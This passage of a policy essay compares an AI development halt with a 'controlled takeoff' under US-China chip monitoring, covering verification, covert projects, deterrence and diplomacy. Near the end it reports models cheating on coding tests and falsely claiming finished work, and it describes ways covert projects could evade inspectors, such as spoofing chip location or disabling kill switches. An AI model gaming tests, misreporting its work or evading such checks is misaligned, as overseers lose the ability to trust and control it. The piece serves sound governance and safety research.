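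How much a halt helps would depend on what people did during it. Researchers could work out what makes a safety case convincing, and governments could train inspectors without companies pressing them for a decision. But the inspectors would have only small training runs and existing models to practise on. Under Plan A, regulators would learn by judging a series of stronger systems, and might make their worst mistakes while the models were still weak enough to control. They would also be learning from an industry that wanted every system approved.

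## Checking compliance and catching covert projects

Even a rule as simple as "no large training runs" does little good if a rival can break it unnoticed. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to comply, so both strategies need inspections, which start with AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how governments could use chips for monitoring, either by controlling where the chips go or by changing how they work.

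### Finding the chips

Governments would have to locate existing chips, gather them where inspectors can reach them, and follow new ones from the factory. *Introducing Plan A* treats tracking new chips as the easy part, because the few companies and factories that design and make them are all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. The two governments would order the factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to American rules for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections.

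Auditors can count chips at the factory, but confirming that a chip contains only what its design specifies is harder. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys the ways an attacker could corrupt a chip during design or production, and finds that no single safeguard is enough. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on data reported by the chips themselves.

Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records should show where the rest are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because several small sites could train one model together. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

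Later, chips might be able to prove their location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could keep answering from the declared building after moving the chip.

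### The 98.5 per cent estimate

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small companies' servers. The interview's summary puts the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Those figures depend on owners declaring their sites and letting a rival power install devices, some of which don't exist yet. They also exclude inspectors' salaries and intelligence work.

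The project's supplement *Covert AI Projects* analyses deliberate cheating. A reader quoted its main estimate in the discussion under a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 per cent range assumes that both the Chinese diversion and the American countermeasures are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody later discovers the covert project.

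Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were under inspection. The supplement's estimate doesn't support this, because it is a share of the whole world's chips. In the scenario, China has only about 8 per cent of the world's compute before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson. A hidden stock of 1.4 per cent of the world total would therefore be more than a sixth of China's compute. American inspectors would know much less about China's chips than Alexander suggests, though the hidden stock would still be tiny compared with the legal projects.

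Smuggling provides a partial test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for about 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate has left no public trace. This makes it less likely that customer records would reveal every chip. But 660,000 is about 0.24 per cent of the 280 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario when the first declarations take place, which is well inside the AI Futures range. That range therefore looks plausible as a share of the world total, as long as smuggling does not grow as fast as the market.

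### What inspectors would have to show

Once inspectors know where the chips are, under a halt they must show that nobody is using them for large training runs and that banned research has stopped. Under a controlled takeoff, large training runs are legal, so inspectors must show that each run uses the approved method and no more than the approved compute, that the model they test is the one the developer trained, and that no second project is hidden on the same machines.

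A halt lets inspectors use cruder tools, because engineers can make most data centres physically bad at training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to anything outside. Text takes up little data, so the group can still run a chatbot. But to train one large model, many groups would have to exchange updates to its weights, usually many thousands of times. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte per second.

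This limit requires only small changes to existing technology, but it would not enforce the MIRI draft's cap by itself. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any outside connection, so enforcing the cap would require smaller groups or further checks by inspectors. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit. It could work in Plan A's data centres that serve customers, and the AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop such "inference-only" retrofits. It would not help in Plan A's research centres, where inspectors have to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

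Inspectors would probably use compute accounting to check for forbidden runs. The operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the log entries are false, checking 300 random entries gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Inspectors also compare the log with the chips' total capacity to make sure the unlogged chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

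This comparison is harder when the cap is low. In a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.97 per cent of that capacity. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, they could leave almost a third unexplained. Inspectors enforcing a halt could tolerate some gaps at first, since a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would produce nothing new. But even a simple cap can be difficult to check unless the hardware itself prevents large training runs.

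### How mature the methods are

Article VII of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book would let inspectors combine methods at each declared site, including cameras, sensors, on-chip devices and repeated workloads. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Available now | Governments may see it as intrusive |
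| Location signals | A chip that has moved | Needs more secure chips | A state might extract the key |
| Power, heat and network sensors | Training disguised as other work | Sensors exist, but reliable classification is difficult | The operator can disguise the signals |
| Limits on outside connections | Training across many groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Each group can still train alone |
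| Repeating logged work | False entries in the log | Early pilot | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | A mismatch between the chip's memory and its declared work | One version might take under two years to design and test | A state might defeat the tamper protection |
| Secure model testing | A developer submitting the wrong model | Basic versions are close | The tests may miss dangerous abilities |
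| Cryptographic proofs | False claims about a computation, without revealing its data | Not practical for AI | Cost |

The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Repeating logged work is more practical but still at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building its pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the problems engineers still have to solve before chips can help police an agreement: resisting attacks by states, protecting owners' data, coping with different chip designs, and reducing cost and lead time.

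Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, writing that most of the methods they had studied needed years of research and development. They also thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. If governments signed an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors. A halt could begin that way more easily than a controlled takeoff could, and even Plan A starts with a brief halt.

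### Checking that research has stopped

A research ban is much harder to check. In his 2026 catalogue of 28 possible methods, Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets people own 16 H100s without registering them, so monitoring chips would miss much of this work. Covert researchers would probably need more chips later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale.

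Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members request an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, though none has ever done so.

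Companies that already do AI research would be easier to monitor. Auditors could work there full-time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978, and AI tools could search the companies' code for banned experiments. Inspectors could also check legal training runs for unpublished methods. A secret laboratory could then use its discoveries on its own chips, but not on monitored ones.

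AI systems that can do research make whistleblowing less reliable. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 0.5 per cent chance of informing on it each year. With 300 staff, the chance that at least one informs is about 78 per cent. If AI systems replaced all but 20 of them, it would fall to about 10 per cent. Inspectors could filter what people ask AI models to do, or restrict monitored chips to approved models, but neither would affect a secret data centre. Scher considers such data centres the most difficult challenge.

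He guesses informally that criminal penalties and lost investment would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher remains unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and a controlled takeoff would not avoid the problem entirely. A company could publish everything that happened in its research centre and still test a forbidden method on eight chips elsewhere.

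### A covert project with 100,000 chips

Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s from inspectors. The chips, cooling and networking would need roughly 140 megawatts of power, which is difficult but perhaps not impossible to conceal. The AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents underneath a hydroelectric power station. Even 100,000 could perform a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap in the draft treaty, in about two months.

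The project's position would differ greatly between the two strategies. The figures for borrowed methods below assume that algorithms normally improve threefold a year. They also assume that under Plan A, regulators cut that growth rate to a third of normal and 67 per cent of the progress leaks, while under a halt, they cut it to a tenth and all the progress leaks.

| | Controlled takeoff, using Plan A's figures | Halt |
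|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips | 1 in 2,800 at the first declarations, 1 in 600,000 by 2034 | Depends on how many chips the treaty lets factories make |
| Best legal AI after several years | As capable as top human experts | About the same as when the halt began |
| Gain from other people's methods over ten years | About 12-fold | About 3-fold |

Kokotajlo judges a covert project by whether it could overtake the legal ones. Under Plan A, he expects the compute outside the agreement to be too small to do that within a couple of years, although over decades it could do "all sorts of things". Under a halt, the legal projects stop advancing, so 100,000 chips give a cheater a much bigger advantage than they would under Plan A. If the cheater improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 during a long halt, as one *AI 2040* author imagined, those chips would do the work of one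 to ten million.

The reply is that a covert project would have much less published research to draw on during a halt. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the discovery of continual learning would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, because every laboratory publishes its work. This is partly why Plan A relies mainly on adding chips. On the assumptions in the table, published research would make the covert project's chips about four times as effective under Plan A as under a halt, but Plan A's legal projects would have gained far more from their extra chips.

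Kokotajlo is therefore probably right about relative advantage. The reply is stronger on how soon a covert project would become dangerous at all. Under a halt, such a project would have fewer methods to copy, no stronger models to steal and, if governments limited chip production, fewer chips to divert. Under Plan A there would be 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so diverting one in 600,000 would double the project's size.

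If the main danger is a government using secret AI to dominate others, the more advanced AI systems that Plan A allows would help that government's rivals defend themselves. If the main danger is a covert project losing control of a superintelligence, it matters more how soon the project could build one, and a halt would probably delay that. The AI systems allowed under Plan A might still help contain the damage, but nobody knows whether systems at the level of human experts could stop a superintelligence.

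A covert project is also more likely to succeed the longer the restraint lasts. Alexander reports an estimate that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The project in our example has a fifth of the chips in the Chinese scenario. By the AI Futures Project's rule that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, its own research would go about 3.5 times more slowly. It would have little time to succeed during a five-year halt but plenty during a forty-year one. An *AI 2040* author hopes that by 2040, lie detectors and better inspection technology will make everyone confident that no covert project exists. Under a halt, the AI available to help invent these tools would be weaker.

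Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, as some critics think, then companies with vastly more chips could do it in a few months. He says those critics should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument for some kind of restraint, but it gives no reason to prefer a controlled takeoff to a halt.

### Threatening to destroy data centres

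Governments also have to deter cheating they can detect. The MIRI draft would permit sabotage and military strikes against violators. Plan A relies on what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

The idea resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under it, rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI, starting with covert interference in training runs and could go as far as attacking data centres. The three thought this already described relations between the leading AI powers. Hendrycks complained in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the scenario didn't mention the proposal. Plan A differs in that the two sides agree beforehand to make their new data centres vulnerable.

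One way to do this is with kill switches. Each new American chip would need regular codes from China to keep working, and each Chinese chip would need codes from the United States. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building many small security blocks into each chip, any one of which could stop the chip. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would use a number of transistors equal to about half a per cent of those in an H100.

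Governments that distrusted this technology could rely on Plan A's other safeguard, which is to build new data centres where the rival could seize them. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. He fears that missile strikes on data centres in Virginia, close to Washington, could easily start a world war. He thinks attacks on remote sites in third countries would be less dangerous, but could still lead to one.

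Davidson doubts that the threat would work. He calculates that after three years of building chips under Plan A, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks, so a delay of even a few days in detecting it could be fatal. A cheater might also disable its kill switches in advance, or copy its model weights to another site before its data centres were destroyed. Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency to speed up detection, because outsiders would see new activity immediately instead of waiting for an auditor's monthly visit.

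Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it discourages the punishment. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own new ones too. Only chips from before the deal would survive, so China would go from having about half of America's compute to having a tenth. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

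China would have good reason to act only if p × L were greater than D, where p is the chance that the American project ends in disaster, L is the harm to China if it does, and D is the harm from destroying both sides' compute. D grows as the economy comes to depend on AI. Kokotajlo wants D to be high, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He accepts that a future president might claim to have solved alignment and go ahead while other governments hesitated. He still prefers this to the current race, because regulators would have had several years to study the evidence. The regulators could still badly underestimate p.

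Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies.

These measures would do little to stop a covert project. Its operators would not install kill switches, and they would probably hide the chips on their own territory. Under either strategy, another government that discovered the site would have to rely on diplomatic pressure, sabotage or an attack on the country that built it.

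## Whether governments would agree to one more readily than the other

Inspectors can see only what governments let them see. Some people in AI safety think leaders might accept inspections for the sake of a controlled takeoff but would never accept a halt. Arnold agrees that a halt would be very hard to get, but he doubts that a controlled takeoff would be much easier.

### The shared first step

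Arnold's main reason is that both strategies begin with governments gathering the world's AI chips where rivals can inspect them. He thinks leaders willing to take such a costly step would find it easier to accept the further steps to a halt.

Let p be the chance that governments gather and monitor the chips, h the chance that they then agree to a halt, and c the chance that they then agree to a controlled takeoff that works. The overall chances are p × h for a halt and p × c for a controlled takeoff, so their ratio depends only on h and c. If p were 5 per cent, h 30 per cent and c 40 per cent, a halt would have a 1.5 per cent chance and a controlled takeoff 2 per cent. Anyone who calls a halt impossible and a controlled takeoff realistic must therefore believe that h is tiny compared with c.

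The argument's weakness is that p may differ between the two strategies. When deciding whether to gather the chips, leaders would consider what would happen afterward. Companies that expected to keep training and selling models would have less reason to resist than companies that expected a ban.

Another supporter of shutdown described a halt as everything in Plan A plus two or three more steps, and thought it strange to suppose that those last steps would be the impossible ones. This is a fair argument that a halt is not much harder to reach than Plan A, but if a halt needs every step of Plan A and more, it cannot be the more likely of the two. Arnold's version of the argument avoids this problem because he compares a halt with a controlled takeoff that works, which needs extra steps of its own, such as a regulator that can tell good safety cases from bad ones.

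A defender of Plan A replied that a shutdown was probably a bit harder to get, though not obviously so. A shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike the technology industry, whereas Plan A would automate large parts of the economy before the final handover to AI.

### "Everyone stop" as a Schelling point

Arnold also thinks governments could coordinate more easily on stopping than on slowing down and trying to solve alignment with current techniques. He calls stopping the clearer Schelling point, an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if neither could contact the other. Many chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

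Schelling's later work supports Arnold. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that "no gas" is a simple rule for two armies to keep, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP rather than zero, and that number is no more obvious a choice than 10^23 or 10^25. Negotiators could agree to a shutdown in principle and still spend years arguing over the cap.

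A Schelling point also helps most when the parties want the same outcome, and it does not remove a motive to cheat. Suppose a government values winning the race at W more than a joint halt, values a catastrophe at L less than a joint halt, and puts the chance of catastrophe at q. If it expects to escape detection, cheating looks worthwhile when (1 − q) × W exceeds q × L. If L is ten times W, the government will want to cheat whenever it puts q below about 9 per cent.

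A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger would therefore need little enforcement to keep to a halt. President Trump talks about AI as a race. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after his November meeting with Xi Jinping that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.

Simplicity may matter more in winning public support than in diplomacy. One writer who preferred a conditional pause accepted that an unconditional one is easier to explain, and guessed that a public campaign can convey about five words. But the writer thought this advantage would mostly disappear once officials had to carry out the policy, because governments routinely enforce far more complicated rules.

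### What frightening demonstrations change

Arnold expects political limits to shift as AI systems become more alarming, and he wants treaty proposals ready when they do. He thinks an ideal demonstration would clearly threaten particular leaders in several countries at once, without being a crime. It would also rely as little as possible on general intelligence, so that nobody would have to build a dangerous system to stage it.

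The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent. As The Korea Times recounts, the Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed on the binding Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments did not agree to a complete phase-out until 1990.

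The AI incidents of 2026 have had mixed effects. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health data portal. In November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. The announcement came after he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages.

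According to Frudd, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed AI-driven attacks on Chinese models and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A frightening incident can thus strengthen the case for racing if leaders think the danger comes from a rival rather than from the technology. Arnold's ideal demonstration partly allows for this, since it would show a threat to several countries, and their leaders would find it harder to blame one another.

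### What companies and leaders want

AI companies would probably fight a halt harder than a controlled takeoff. Under Plan A, the leading companies would lose their secrets, but they could go on selling stronger models for years, and companies further behind would gain from the published research. The industry might therefore split over Plan A, but almost no frontier developer would have a reason to support a halt. According to Frudd, Trump has said he would accept moderate AI rules, but not ones that would wipe out trillions of dollars in value. Supporters of a controlled takeoff could claim that it meets that condition, which would be very difficult for supporters of a halt.

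One of Arnold's readers, who also wanted a shutdown, suggested that political leaders might accept a large risk to everyone else if they believed superintelligence could save their own lives. Most people with political power are over 50 and can expect to die of natural causes unless medicine advances quickly. The reader took the researcher Paul Christiano, who put the risk from misalignment at about 20 per cent, as a typical expert optimist, and thought many leaders would privately take those odds. Fear of losing to a foreign enemy would push them in the same direction.

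The risk a leader would accept depends on how likely he thinks AI medicine is to save his life. Suppose he has a 50 per cent chance of living through a long delay, and thinks that AI developed without delay would save him in a quarter of the cases where he would otherwise die. His chance of survival would then rise to 62.5 per cent if no catastrophe occurred. If he cared only about his own survival, he would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 20 per cent. If he thought AI would save him in only one such case in twenty, the most he would accept would be just under 5 per cent.

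Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and people living to 150. The conversation is evidence that leaders think about longer lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk a catastrophe to get them.

Other readers gave good reasons to doubt the argument. Leaders' concern for their children and grandchildren would be enough to make them cautious. One reader thought most people would refuse even a 5 per cent risk of destroying the world in return for much better lives, because the idea horrifies them. Another pointed out that many people dismiss radical life extension as science fiction, and that specialised medical AI might deliver it without superintelligence. The first reader accepted much of this, but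 still feared that leaders who wanted to go ahead would persuade themselves that alignment was easy.

Arnold asked why such motives should threaten a halt more than a controlled takeoff, since an impatient government could cheat on either. The reader answered that a controlled takeoff would let governments run advanced projects openly. By 2035, Plan A would have AIs at the level of top human experts working on medicine, so an impatient leader would have less reason to break the agreement. The draft treaty on a halt would allow drug discovery with specialised systems, which might produce important treatments but would excite him less. However, Plan A would also keep him within reach of superintelligence for years, and he would have more powerful systems to use if his patience ran out.

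### What voters say

Polls show more public support for caution than most politicians have expressed. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told 20,810 American adults about the open letter on a pause, then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 per cent supported it. That year the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and found 51 per cent in favour of a pause and 25 per cent against.

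Two 2025 polls of American adults covered lasting policy on AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 people that autumn, 64 per cent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Five per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.

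For a simple random sample of 2,000, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Wording probably matters more, as the 18-point gap between the two 2023 polls suggests. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on this issue. These polls were taken before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

None of the four polls offered a choice between a halt and slow development under joint control. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent could include supporters of both, because Plan A would also forbid superintelligence until researchers had a strong case that it was safe. The polls are better evidence that voters reject the race. They also lend some support to the reader who thought ordinary people would refuse the gamble, although no respondent had to weigh a stated risk of catastrophe against a cure for ageing.

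Public opinion on data centres may favour a halt over Plan A. Voters in both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, according to KJZZ. Plan A would involve building them on an enormous scale, so a halt, or the Plan A* variant with fewer chips, would fit public opinion much better. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, goes further and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

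### Past bans and past limits

Governments have tried both kinds of rule on other dangerous technologies.

| Precedent | Rule | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning, 2005 | Non-binding call for a ban | National laws only | No confirmed birth of a cloned human |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Total ban on developing or keeping the weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
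| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Total ban on one class of American and Soviet missiles | Inspections on site | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear power allowed, new nuclear-armed states forbidden | International inspections | Most members complied, but Iraq hid a weapons programme and North Korea left and built a bomb |
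| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Numerical limits on warships | No inspectors | The limits mostly held for over a decade, until Japan withdrew |

Human cloning seems like the most favorable case for a simple ban, since almost every government opposed cloning to produce babies. But governments failed to agree on a binding treaty because some also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. They settled for a nonbinding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Talks on banning AI research could fail similarly if governments disagreed about whether to include fields such as interpretability. Compliance on cloning has been good, but this is weaker evidence about AI, because cloning a person would bring little profit and no military advantage.

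The rule against biological weapons was clear, and the United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for such weapons. But there were no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could gain by cheating. Its programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Scher and colleagues include inspections in their proposed treaty, so this precedent counts mainly against a ban that governments agree on first and work out how to verify later.

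The INF Treaty is better evidence for Arnold. Finding one banned missile was enough to establish a violation, so inspectors did not need to count the rest. Negotiators took about six years to agree on it, compared with nine for START I, which limited the number of long-range weapons. Two treaties cannot prove that a ban is easier to agree on than a limit, particularly since Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in power made both possible.

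With nuclear tests, however, the simpler rule, a total ban, was harder to agree on because it was harder to check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground explosions, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating with its own instruments. A complete ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. Violations of the Montreal Protocol were easier to detect. When producers in eastern China broke the ban on one CFC, scientists found the extra emissions in air samples from far away, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace.

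Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for a controlled takeoff, since they let countries use a dangerous technology in return for inspections. Iraq hid its weapons programme from inspectors, who mostly visited declared sites. After the programme was exposed following the 1991 Gulf War, governments agreed on a stronger system with wider access. A managed regime should be corrected in this way after a failure, but governments had the chance to correct this one because Iraq had not yet built a bomb and a single bomb would not have ended the world. Unlike nuclear reactors, the AIs permitted under a controlled takeoff would also help to build more powerful successors.

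Governments have generally accepted total bans when they saw little value in what they gave up, or when they could check that others had given it up too. AI is valuable, and much of the checking is still untested, as the previous section described. History therefore supports Arnold somewhat on the clarity of a ban, but less on whether governments would accept one.

### The talks between the United States and China

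In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted in May 2026 that little cooperation on AI had followed. That month, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal two governments can easily share while racing each other.

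The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and open the channel for reporting AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round.

An incident channel would be hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. An autonomous agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the two countries' relationship would allow.

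The two leaders went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not undertake major military actions autonomously. VOA reported that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day but gave no details.

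Neither leader has proposed slowing down. Trump, who backed the voluntary White House accord in September, told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. China sounds more willing to accept international rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. But supporting a UN role does not commit China to stop training models, and Trump's remark suggests that he would reject the forum China prefers.

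The chip dispute is moving the US and China away from the cooperation that both strategies need. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. KJZZ reports that Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Such a ban would make American chips easier to count, but it would prevent one of Plan A's safeguards, in which each side places new data centres where the other could seize them.

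The talks may slightly favour a controlled takeoff. Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Governments that intend to keep approving new models need shared answers to such questions much more than governments that intend to stop.

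The incident channel could serve either strategy. But Arnold considers joint control of the chips the decisive step, and the two governments have announced nothing that would let either inspect the other's chips.

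## Whether advanced AI can help make its successors safe

Governments that gained joint control of the chips would still have to decide whether to let anyone train stronger models on them. That decision depends largely on whether those models could help solve alignment before they became too dangerous to use.

Supporters of a controlled takeoff believe AI can become capable enough to greatly speed up alignment research, including the hard parts, while people can still keep it from doing serious harm. The strategy works only if this range of ability is wide enough for regulators to stop development before nobody can reliably contain the AI. Many supporters of a halt think AI will pass that point before it can do the hard parts of the research, and so will already be too dangerous to trust by the time it can help with them.

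One critic of Plan A wrote that alignment research is not limited by the things current AIs are good at or seem likely to become good at. A defender thought AIs under strict control could plausibly do work that humanity's survival depended on, but was not confident. If they could not, the defender said, Plan A would fall back on something like enhancing human intelligence.

Besides containing the AI, researchers would have to be able to tell whether its work was correct, because even a securely contained AI could give them a wrong answer that they believed.

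### The 2023 argument for studying stronger models

The idea that alignment researchers need strong models is older than Plan A. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so developers have to see how it misbehaves, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

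Belrose drew her evidence from the history of alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodox because no experiment could refute them. She also feared a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause, and thought that a worldwide ban might lead to tyranny. She put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent, so she thought a pause would bring little benefit.

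Critics replied that the failure of the old theories did not show that the newer methods worked. If alignment is very hard, both could fail. Training a model on human ratings of its answers might only teach it to play a nicer character, without changing what it would do when the stakes were high.

Nobody paused, so her prediction of a winter remains untested. She was right that later models would have failures worth studying that GPT-4 was too weak to show, especially when they work as agents for hours or days. But she seems to have been too confident in the methods of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. After three more years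 of working with stronger models, researchers have learned a great deal about how models fail but less about how to confirm that a fix has worked.

### Ten known failures

In 2026 researchers began to test whether AI could fix alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten familiar ones, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score.

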